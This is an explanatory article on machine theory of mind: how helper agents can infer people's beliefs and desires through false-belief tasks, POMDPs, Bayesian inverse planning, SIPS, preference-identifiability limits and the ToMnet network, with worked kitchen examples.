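# Machines that model other agents' beliefs and desires in order to help them

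## What does it mean for a machine to model another agent's beliefs and desires?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and to predict from them what that agent will do. People rely on it all day. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Researchers in artificial intelligence try to build the same ability into machines, partly so that the machines can help people. A household robot or a software assistant could do more if it worked out for itself what someone was trying to do and noticed what they had got wrong. The *helper* is the artificial agent that gives the assistance, and the *person* is the agent it assists, although in many experiments the person is simulated.

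### A chimpanzee, a marble and a basket

The usual definition of theory of mind goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who held that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were hung overhead, lying outside the bars, blocked by a box, or blocked by a box full of cement blocks. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff suggested that Sarah attributed to the man a wish for the banana and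 knowledge of how to get it. They admitted that the experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done. They called the second explanation empathy and described it as "a theory of mind restricted to purpose", meaning that Sarah grasped what the man wanted but inferred nothing about what he knew.

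To distinguish an agent's beliefs from its goals, an experimenter needs a case in which the agent is wrong, because an observer can predict the behaviour of an agent with true beliefs from its goal and the facts alone. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces the abstract of a 1983 study in which Wimmer and Perner gave children such a case. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and the object is moved while he is away. The child, who has seen all of this, must point to where the character will look when he returns. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

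This is the false-belief task. Its best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1985), who simplified it, as Bloom and German (2000) recount, so that children with autism could take it. The story runs as follows:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble.

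The right answer is the basket, but younger children tend to say the box, where the marble really is. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, describe two control questions: where the marble is now, and where it was at the start. A child who can answer both has followed the story, so a wrong answer about Sally is less likely to come from forgetting.

Passing a false-belief test is weaker evidence of understanding beliefs than it seems. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes experiments by Fabricius and colleagues that added a third box, which stayed empty throughout. Young children named the original box half the time and the empty one the other half. This is consistent with a simpler rule, that someone who missed the move will go to a wrong place, which always gives the right answer when there are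 only two boxes. A machine could pass the two-box test with the same rule. Failure is also hard to interpret because, as Bloom and German point out, a child must also follow two characters and remember two locations.

### Why a helper needs both

Agents act to get what they want based on what they believe, and neither their desires nor their beliefs predict much alone. Wimmer and Perner showed this by continuing their story. The character, who still thinks the object is in the first place, now wants either to tell a friend truthfully where it is or to deceive an antagonist. He will send the friend to the first place but the antagonist to the second, where the object really is. His belief is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from his desire. Children who had correctly identified his belief predicted both outcomes 85% of the time.

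It is hard for an observer to infer a person's beliefs and desires from an action, because one action fits several pairs of belief and desire. Suppose a person walks to a kitchen drawer that holds spoons and used to hold a cup, which somebody has moved to the cupboard. She may want a spoon and correctly believe that the spoons are in the drawer, or she may want the cup and wrongly believe that it is still there. She walks to the drawer either way, but only in the second case does she need help, which is to be told that the cup is in the cupboard. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar mix-up over a cup and a drawer to illustrate what a service robot has to recognise.

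The helper needs to know what a person desires to know what to help with, and what she believes to know whether she will make a mistake without help. Ignoring beliefs also distorts the helper's estimate of desires. If she walks to a drawer of spoons because she wrongly believes it holds something else she wants, a helper that assumes everyone is well informed will infer that she wants a spoon and hand her one.

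Children can help others in many ways before they understand that someone can hold a false belief. Rakoczy (2022) separates two stages. From about nine months, infants have what he calls perception–goal psychology: they keep track of what others can see and what others are trying to reach. This is enough for them to pick up an object that an adult has dropped by accident and still needs, and to leave it alone when the adult dropped it on purpose. Belief–desire psychology, which lets a child represent someone as mistaken, arrives at around four. Some researchers have claimed that infants already understand false beliefs, but according to the encyclopedia, that finding is contentious and most of the field still places the ability in the preschool years. A machine can likewise be a good helper in many situations without a model of belief.

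### The person's problem, and the helper's view of it

The most common mathematical form for all this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of acting step by step when the state of the world is not fully seen. Cassandra and Kaelbling (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, start from the observation that agents in real environments rarely have complete information and must act anyway. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the techniques for solving such problems over from operations research. A POMDP has these parts:

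- The **state** is how the world is at a given moment: the cup is in the cupboard, the person is by the door.
- An **action** is something the agent can do, such as opening a drawer. For each state and action the model gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters to that probability.
- An **observation** is what the agent perceives after acting, which may be incomplete or misleading.
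- The **reward** is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. It plays the part of desire.
- The **belief state** is the probability the agent gives to each possible state, in view of everything it has observed so far.

The agent cannot see the true state, so it cannot plan from it. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* makes explicit that the agent therefore plans over states of information. In these terms, a false belief is a belief state that puts most of its probability on a state other than the actual one.

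After an observation, the new probability of each state in the belief state is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of the observation if that state were true. Suppose the person gives a probability of 0.8 to the cup being in the drawer and 0.2 to it being in the cupboard. She opens the drawer and sees no cup, but the drawer is so cluttered that she would miss a cup in it one time in ten. The drawer now has weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the cupboard has weight 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.71, so she turns to the cupboard.

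The helper sees what the person does and may see the whole kitchen, but it cannot see her reward or her belief state. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment with the same arrangement, in which observers look down on a campus where someone is walking to lunch at one of several food trucks and cannot see every parking spot. From a single path, the observers have to judge how much the walker wants each truck and where the walker thought it was parked. Programs usually do this by Bayesian inference, running the model backwards from actions to mental states.

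A helper that also acts has a POMDP of its own, and the hidden part of its state includes the contents of another agent's mind. Liu and colleagues formalize this by splitting the state into the physical environment, the agent's memory and the agent's current observations, and the agent's next action depends on all three. Glancing into a drawer would change nothing in a purely physical model, but in theirs it changes the agent's memory and therefore its next action.

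### Beliefs about beliefs

People also model other people's minds. Suppose that, in the story of Sally and Anne, Sally peeps through the window while Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice. Sally now believes, correctly, that the marble is in the box, but Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. A belief about another agent's belief is called a nested belief, and one level of nesting is called second-order. Because of her nested belief, Anne expects Sally to look in the basket, although Sally will look in the box.

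Mental states can be nested further, as in Premack and Woodruff's example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They reckon that people become uncomfortable at about four levels. Even one level matters to a helper. If the person assumes that the helper saw her move the cup, she will not mention it, and a helper that does not model this assumption may take her silence to mean that the cup has not moved.

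### Four ways to hold the model

The drawer example looks different depending on how a machine stores it.

A machine can model another agent's beliefs and desires with explicit symbols, such as one entry recording that a person wants a cup and another that she believes it is in the drawer. The classic systems of this type are belief-desire-intention agents. They draw on the philosopher Bratman's account of practical reasoning, which *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* divides into deciding what to achieve, which produces an intention, and deciding how to achieve it, which produces a plan. Rao and Georgeff (1991) developed a logic that gives intentions equal status with beliefs and desires. An agent may desire many things and act on few of them, and its intentions record what it has settled on. By 1995, OASIS, an air-traffic management system built on these lines, was being tested at Sydney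 airport (Rao and Georgeff, 1995). The beliefs and intentions in such a system are the machine's own, but the machine models another mind when it fills in the same entries for somebody else. Symbols are easy to inspect, but the system must first derive them from camera images and half-finished movements. Mao and colleagues raise that problem for epistemic logic, a related formalism that tracks what each agent believes as events unfold.

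With a probability distribution, the helper can consider several explanations at once. It might give 0.7 to "wants the cup, thinks it is in the drawer" and 0.3 to "wants a spoon, thinks it is in the drawer", then use those probabilities to decide whether to act or ask. A designer usually has to specify the possible goals and beliefs in advance, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten goals and ten supposed locations make a hundred pairs.

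Neural networks such as ToMnet learn by watching many agents, and they model each agent as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its past behaviour. No one has to write down the hypotheses, but no single number stands for the cup, and Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to trace a particular decision back through such a network.

The last option is ordinary text. For example, a language model writes "she thinks the cup is still in the drawer" and rereads the sentence when choosing an action. Text can express almost anything, including nested beliefs. But unlike a logical formula, it has no fixed rules for what follows from it, so the model has to work out the consequences each time and may fail to do so.

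### Theory or simulation

Psychologists disagree about how people model other minds, and *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the main positions. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of minds and test hypotheses against behaviour. According to simulation-theory, they run their own reasoning with the other person's beliefs and desires in place of their own. Premack and Woodruff's empathy reading of Sarah is a simple form of simulation. A helper that simulates can reuse its own planner, which takes little extra work, but it must replace its own knowledge with the person's beliefs. If it leaves in what it knows about the cupboard, it will make the same error that three-year-olds make about Sally and predict that the person goes straight there.

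### Where a formal definition draws the line

Cuzzolin argues that the field has built systems without first saying what a machine theory of mind is, and proposes a definition. Let A be the set of possible agents, E the set of possible environments, M a space of models and O a space of "insights", meaning any conclusions about an agent: its intention, its likely next decision, its emotional state. Machine theory of mind is then the problem of learning a mapping

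f : A × E → M

in which each model m in M is itself a mapping

m : E → O.

The process f takes an agent in its surroundings and produces a model, m, of that agent. Given a scene, m produces insights about the agent. In a second version, f depends only on the agent or its class, so an observer can start with a stereotype of, say, pedestrians and refine it into a model of one neighbour. The process f also changes as evidence comes in. A fixed, hand-written model of a single user would therefore count as one m, and the theory of mind would be the process that learns to produce such models.

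Cuzzolin accompanies the definition with eight principles. Among other things, the observer should begin by simulating itself, seek out evidence when its hypotheses conflict, handle nested beliefs and represent its own uncertainty. Cuzzolin also doubts that machines can learn from labelled examples of true mental states, since nobody has those labels in realistic settings. Machines can instead compare predicted behaviour with observed behaviour.

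Cuzzolin mainly wants to distinguish modelling another agent from pattern recognition. A program that forecasts a pedestrian's path from earlier paths may be accurate, but it cannot explain why the pedestrian is crossing. Cuzzolin asks for such an explanation in the surrounding argument, but the formulas do not require one. They place no restriction on what an insight is, and Cuzzolin's own examples include a likely future decision, so a path predictor that adapts to individual pedestrians would satisfy them. They also permit beliefs and desires as outputs without requiring them. The definition does not cover what the observer should do for the agent it has modelled.

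## How can beliefs and desires be inferred by reasoning backwards from actions?

A planner is a program that takes a goal and a description of the world and works out what to do. Inverse planning works backwards from observed actions to the beliefs and desires that would have made a planner produce them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the problem to vision, in which the brain must recover a scene from an image. Many states of mind can lead a person to open the same kitchen drawer, just as many scenes can produce the same image. The observer therefore needs prior assumptions about what people want and believe.

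### From a planner to a posterior

Bayes' rule combines those assumptions with the evidence:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each belief-desire pair after the observer sees the actions. The last term is the prior, the pair's probability beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer must still divide by the sum, as in the example of the cup.

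The planner supplies the middle term, the likelihood. For each pair, the observer gives the planner the supposed desire as a reward and the supposed belief as a starting point, and the planner computes how good each available action would look to someone with that belief and desire. The observer doesn't need an existing record of how tea drinkers behave in this kitchen. Baker and colleagues point out that some earlier plan-recognition programs did need such a record, or a large set of observed actions to estimate it from.

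If the planner allowed only the best action, a single clumsy step would reduce the probability of the true explanation to zero. Most systems therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | b, d) = exp(β · Q(a, b, d)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, b, d))

Here Q(a, b, d) is the value that an agent with belief b and desire d expects from action a, for instance minus the number of steps left to walk. The sum runs over every available action a′. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. For any β above 0, it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose there are two ways to go and the wrong one adds two steps. With β at about 1.1, the agent goes the right way with probability 0.9, and doubling β raises that to 0.99.

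*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the formula and describes it as a common choice that accounts for non-systematic departures from the best action but not for other kinds of imperfect rationality.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, with probability 0.5 each, and one is in the left cupboard and the other in the right. The helper assigns probability 0.8 to her believing the tea is on the left and the coffee on the right, and 0.2 to her believing the reverse. With probability 0.9, she walks to the cupboard she believes holds the drink she wants, and this time she goes left.

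| She wants | She believes the tea is | Prior | Chance of going left | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | on the left | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| tea | on the right | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| coffee | on the left | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| coffee | on the right | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The weights add up to 0.50, and the two rows for tea make up 0.37 of that, so the probability that she wants tea is 0.74. If the helper had known that she believed the tea was on the left, the probability would have been 0.90. Uncertainty about her belief weakens the inference about her desire, and because of it, the probability of tea would rise only to 0.8 even if she never took a wrong turn. If the helper had no idea which cupboard she thought held the tea, it could infer nothing from her walk about which drink she wanted.

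The probability that she believes the tea is on the left is still 0.8, but the helper has learned how her belief is related to her desire. If she wants tea, she almost certainly thinks it is on the left (0.97), and if she wants coffee, she probably thinks the tea is on the right (0.69).

Now suppose the left cupboard actually holds the coffee. She opens it, looks inside, closes it and walks to the right. She now knows where things are, so a tea drinker would go right with probability 0.9 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.1. Multiplying these into the four weights gives 0.324, 0.009, 0.004 and 0.009. After watching her, the helper can raise the probability that she wants tea to 0.96 and the probability that she set out with the false belief to 0.95.

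### Comparing the method with human judgement

In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on agents that knew the whole maze, so only the agents' goals had to be inferred, not their beliefs. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described as an alien that scientists had filmed, move across a grid towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way and sometimes had a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

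The researchers compared these ratings with four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, one allowed the goal to change, and one allowed the alien to stop at a subgoal first. The fourth was a rule of thumb that picked whatever the alien had last moved towards. The model with changing goals correlated best with the ratings, at 0.97. The subgoal model reached 0.93 and the fixed-goal model 0.82.

The rule of thumb reached 0.96, so it predicted people's answers on most of the animations without a planner. It failed on a small group of paths in mazes where the wall had a gap. An alien that walks around the wall instead of through the gap is probably not going to B, because the gap was the shorter way there. Its next few steps may then fit A and B equally well. Participants still took the detour into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning models predicted, whereas the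 rule of thumb predicted almost equal ratings.

In a second experiment, another sixteen people watched each path to its end and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. The changing-goal model's correlation with their judgments was 0.95, and the rule of thumb's was 0.91. The correlations for the fixed-goal and subgoal models fell to 0.57 and 0.58, because these models give the same answer for every moment of a path.

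In the first experiment, the changing-goal model did best with β at 2.0 and the fixed-goal model with β at 0.5. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it could fit the aliens' turns only as random error. A low fitted β may therefore mean either that the person is erratic or that the model lacks the right explanation.

### The food trucks

An agent that cannot see everything faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In Bayesian theory of mind, an observer inverts a model of this process, reasoning backwards from the agent's actions to infer its beliefs along with its desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires together. Richardson, Baker and colleagues report in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* that the Bayesian account explained well what adults inferred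 from an actor's path.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports a fuller test, set on the campus with food trucks from the previous section. There are two parking spots and three possible trucks: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. A student leaving his office can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so an observer who considered only visible objects as possible goals could not reach this conclusion.

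To reproduce the inference, the model splits the right side of Bayes' rule into four factors:

P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | view, old belief) × P(view | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

In the model, the student starts with a belief and a desire in some situation, and his position determines what he can see. He updates his belief based on what he sees, then acts on the updated belief. Each step takes a little effort, so a long walk suggests that he expected something worth the effort. His choice of action is Boltzmann-rational, with β fitted to the participants' ratings.

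In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he had believed at the start, for 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw only the path of an agent with a known order of preference among three food carts, two of which might be closed, and had to work out where the carts stood. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler versions and with a formula that mapped features of the motion directly to ratings. The figures are correlations with the average human judgement.

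| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | beliefs that differ from the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | mental states altogether | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The TrueBelief row matters most for a helper. As expected, a model in which everyone is well informed could not predict judgements of belief, but it also predicted judgements of desire less accurately. People evidently use what they think the student believed when they judge what he wants, as the tea example suggests they should.

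Other parts of the result are weaker than they look in the table. The motion formula did as well as the full model on beliefs, although it had ten weights fitted to the ratings and its predictions fell into two clusters. The 0.91 figure for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as whether the student turned back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's remaining correlation with the desire ratings was 0.07, compared with 0.28 for beliefs. They also left out five scenarios that made no sense for a rational agent.

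A high correlation in these experiments means that the model agrees with human observers, not that it is right about the person observed. The student was a triangle moving along a scripted path, so it had no real preferences to check the model's answer against. Baker and colleagues suggest people may well attribute more rationality to others than others have. If so, a helper built to match human judgement would make the same mistake.

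### People who plan only a few steps ahead

A person can know where everything is and still plan badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze of locked doors, single-use keys and coloured gems. One agent wants the blue gem but can no longer reach it after using its first key on the door that brings it closer, when it should have collected two other keys first. Boltzmann rationality explains this path poorly because it treats every step as a separate mistake, whereas the agent made one mistake by stopping its planning too early and then carried out its plan correctly.

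Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore moved the randomness from the actions into the planning. Their agent searches ahead from its current state, favoring states that seem to lie on an efficient route to the goal, with some randomness in the order. It stops after a random number of states, which is seldom very large. It then follows the partial plan to the most promising state it found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

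To infer the goal of such an agent, they developed sequential inverse plan search, or SIPS, which tracks a limited set of hypotheses called particles:

1. SIPS draws a set of particles, each with a possible goal and an initially empty plan.
2. When it observes a new step, it extends only those plans that do not yet reach that step.
3. It multiplies the weight of each particle by the probability of the observation under that particle's plan. The total weight of the particles that share a goal is the current probability of that goal.
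4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, SIPS replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones. It can also try out a goal that it had dropped, or revise a plan from the point where it stopped matching the person's path.

The observer assumes that the person limits how much they plan, so it never needs a complete plan for every goal and only adds a few steps to plans that have run out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from behaviour and here required a Boltzmann policy for each goal in advance. Three quarters of the way along the path, SIPS ranked the right gem first in 74% of the keys-and-gems problems. The standard version of Bayesian IRL did so in 33%, which is chance with three gems, and took 154 seconds per step on average, compared with 0.86 for SIPS. On a network-security problem with 20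 goals and about 10³⁰ states, SIPS scored 87% and Bayesian IRL 5%. In a taxi world of only 125 states, where computing complete policies is easy, Bayesian IRL did better, scoring 92% to SIPS's 67%.

This comparison favors SIPS because the imperfect paths came from the kind of agent SIPS assumes. On paths from five human volunteers, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in a task of spelling words with blocks, again at the three-quarter point.

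Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer goals from ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The average human answers correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a version of the rival method that was given the paths in advance. In one path, the agent seemed to head for the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key that it needed to reach the blue gem. When it turned, both the people and SIPS revised their inferences, but the rival method still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because under Boltzmann noise an agent may easily undo its last few steps by accident. The samples are tiny, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a pilot study.

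SIPS allows for planning errors but not for false beliefs about the maze. If an agent walked to an empty corner because it thought a key was there, SIPS would attribute the move to poor planning or a different goal.

### Why the cost grows

To compute an exact posterior, the observer must solve a planning problem for every pair of belief and desire it considers. Suppose five objects could each be in any of ten places. The person might then believe in any of 100,000 arrangements, so with five possible goals the observer has 500,000 planning problems to solve, and more if the person might be unsure where the objects are. Baker and colleagues kept their 2017 experiments small enough to work through all the combinations, and noted that doing so could be intractable in more complex settings.

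Sampling reduces the number of plans, but a sample may miss the true hypothesis, and if it does, reweighting cannot recover it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this with a program that uses its observations to propose goals and then tests them by inverse planning. In the block-spelling task, an "i" sitting on an "n" leads it to propose "pink", so it doesn't have to search a whole dictionary. Its planner also searches only states near the current one.

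*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes inverse planning combined with language models as still too slow to run while someone is waiting for help. It instead trains a language model to propose beliefs and goals, with probabilities, in a single pass. The model is rewarded according to how likely the observed actions would be given those beliefs and goals.

### Telling a desire from an error

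Inverse planning assumes a planner and infers the desire from the person's actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing either the planner or the desire. They describe a human as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function that records what the person values and p is a planner that contains all the person's skill and bias. The planner turns R into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

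Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour, because for any R there is some p that turns it into π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that always work:

- The person values nothing and follows π out of fixed habit.
- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes, moment by moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person hates doing exactly what π prescribes and always picks the worst option available.

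The same trick can reverse any sensible explanation. A person who wants tea and usually chooses the right cupboard behaves just like one who wants to avoid tea but usually chooses the wrong cupboard for that goal. In the worked example with a known belief, lowering the reliability from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the probability that she wants tea from 0.90 to 0.10.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists usually do, does not rule out these oddities. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. The three odd pairs add only a few lines to π, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic pair is longer because it must also record how strongly each bias affects the person and in which situations. They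 prove the claim about the odd pairs, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that realistic pairs are longer, based on the complexity of human biases and people's disagreement about what counts as rational.

Beliefs are ambiguous in a similar way. A helper predicts the same walk whether the person wants tea and believes it is in a particular cupboard, or wants coffee and believes the coffee is there. In the kitchen example, the helper could tell these explanations apart once she looked into the cupboard, because it assumed that people believe what they see. The food-truck model relies on the same assumption. It is a very good assumption, but the helper started with it rather than learning it from her movements.

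### How a wrong model becomes confident

If a helper's assumptions are wrong, more evidence can make it more certain of a false conclusion. Suppose the person takes three steps to the left, and each step has a 0.9 chance of being towards the cupboard she has in mind. A helper that assumes she knows the tea is on the left will now be 99.9% sure that she wants tea. A helper that assigns a probability of only 0.8 to her knowing this will be 80% sure, and further steps to the left will not make it any surer. If she wants coffee and has mixed up the cupboards, both helpers are mistaken, but only the second is still uncertain enough to have a reason to ask her.

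Lowering β delays this error without removing it. If each step is right with probability 0.6, the overconfident helper is 77% sure after three steps but more than 99.9% sure after twenty. The formula treats errors as independent, while a false belief or a bad habit produces the same error repeatedly. Someone who is trying to eat less sugar may take a biscuit every afternoon, and a helper that assumes Boltzmann rationality will count each biscuit as new evidence that she wants them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that found this kind of failure when people deviate systematically from rationality.

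A wrong model of how an agent plans does not always make inference much less accurate. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on agents that planned differently from its assumptions, its accuracy in the gem maze mostly stayed between 53% and 80%, compared with 73% for matching agents. It rose to 90% when the agents judged distance better than SIPS assumed. In the block task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% for agents that could judge only crudely how far they were from finishing. All these agents were pursuing one of a few listed goals, so misjudging how they planned was a mild error compared with misunderstanding what someone values.

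### How far the remedies go

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, and they propose giving machines such "normative assumptions" too. Every system in this section already has some. The planners all pursue their goals and never flee from them, walking takes effort, and the prior in *NIPE* gives nearby goals a higher probability. These assumptions are enough to choose between tea and coffee, since a person who reliably does the opposite of what she wants is very unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can work well on well-specified problems. It is much harder to tell whether someone who works late every night loves the job or cannot stop, and the answer may depend mostly on what the designer assumed.

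A helper can also learn how a person errs. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) allow for a prior over β, so that the helper can estimate a person's reliability along with her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans and colleagues inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in a more flexible planner that starts out noisily rational and adapts to a person who errs systematically. These methods can correct a moderate bias of a kind the designer foresaw, but they do not escape the objection, because starting near rationality is itself a normative assumption.

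The remaining option is to use evidence other than movement. The 2024 system multiplies the likelihood of the person's words into the same posterior. In the kitchen example, suppose the helper asks the person which drink she wants after she has gone left, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If she says tea, the probability that she wants tea rises from 0.74 to 0.98, and the probability that she thinks the tea is on the left rises from 0.80 to 0.96, even though the helper didn't ask about the cupboards. But an answer is also an action, so the helper needs a model of how people's answers relate to what they want. That model is easy to get right for drinks but not for a person's deeper values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

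## How can a neural network learn to model agents by watching them?

Inverse planning requires someone to write a planner and guess how people err. A neural network can instead learn regularities in behaviour from examples. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with a network called ToMnet. ToMnet ran only in small grid mazes and is now eight years old, but researchers who train networks on agents' recorded paths, called trajectories, still start from its design.

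### Learning to learn about strangers

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet by meta-learning, which here means learning how to learn about an unfamiliar agent from little evidence. In each round of training, the network received a few past episodes of one agent, and often the beginning of a new episode, and had to predict what that agent would do next. The next round used another agent, so memorising any one of them helped little, and the network had to get good at identifying what set the current agent apart.

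ToMnet has three parts:

- The **character net** turns each past episode into a vector and adds the vectors together. The sum summarises what the agent is usually like.
- The **mental state net** takes the current episode so far, together with the character vector, and produces a summary of the agent's present state of mind.
- The **prediction net** takes both summaries and the current layout of the maze. It outputs the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object, and the positions that the agent is likely to occupy later.

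In the kitchen, the character net might infer from last week's episodes that the person drinks tea, and the mental state net might infer from the last minute that she has already looked in the left cupboard. Training does not require this division, however, because it adjusts all three nets together using only the errors in the final predictions.

For the expected positions, ToMnet predicts a successor representation, which gives every square s a weight:

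SR(s) = (1/Z) Σ γᵏ · [the agent is at s after k steps]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Almost all the weight falls on the next few steps when γ is 0.5, while the whole route counts when γ is 0.99.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call ToMnet's trained weights a *general theory of mind* because they encode general expectations about agents. They call its summaries of a single agent an *agent-specific theory of mind*. These correspond to the prior and the posterior in inverse planning, but ToMnet does most of its computing during training. In most of the experiments, it trained on 32 million examples (2 million batches of 16), and each prediction then took one pass through the network.

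### From random walkers to trained agents

The simplest agents had no goals. On a grid of 11 by 11 squares, each one moved up, down, left or right or stayed put, with fixed probabilities of its own. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how mixed an agent's behaviour is. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent repeats one favourite action, while at α = 3 most agents use all five. If an agent has chosen an action n times in N observations, the exact Bayesian probability that it will choose it next is

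(n + α) / (N + 5α)

After one step to the left, the probability of another is 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. ToMnet never received the formula for this probability, but after training on 1,000 agents with one value of α, its predictions came close to the exact answer. They were worse for agents with a different α. When the training set mixed agents from the two extremes, its predictions allowed for both kinds. These results did not surprise Rabinowitz and colleagues, but they matter for a helper, which would get its prior from the agents it was trained on. If everyone in the training data has fixed habits, the helper will conclude too much from seeing someone have tea once.

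Each of the next agents strongly preferred one of the four objects in its maze, saw the whole maze and planned an optimal route. After ToMnet saw one past episode of a new agent, its predictions of where the agent would go were broadly right. With no past episodes, it still predicted better than chance, because any agent moves out of a corner or takes the only object within reach. The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a heavy penalty for walking, so these agents usually took whatever was nearest. When an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere. When an agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would take whatever was close next time. An inverse planner would reach similar conclusions by weighing the effort of each trip.

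In the third experiment, the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They earned the most by visiting a subgoal first and then consuming their preferred object. One of the three "species" was blind and received only its own last action and reward, but it had a memory. The second saw a window of 5 by 5 squares but had no memory, and the third had both. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and was tested on another 120. Each set was less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers made four agents from each of 30 trained networks by relabelling the objects.

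To find out which parts of ToMnet mattered, the researchers trained versions with parts removed. The table gives each version's prediction error (loss) on the unfamiliar agents; lower is better.

| Parts included | Next action | Object consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
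| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

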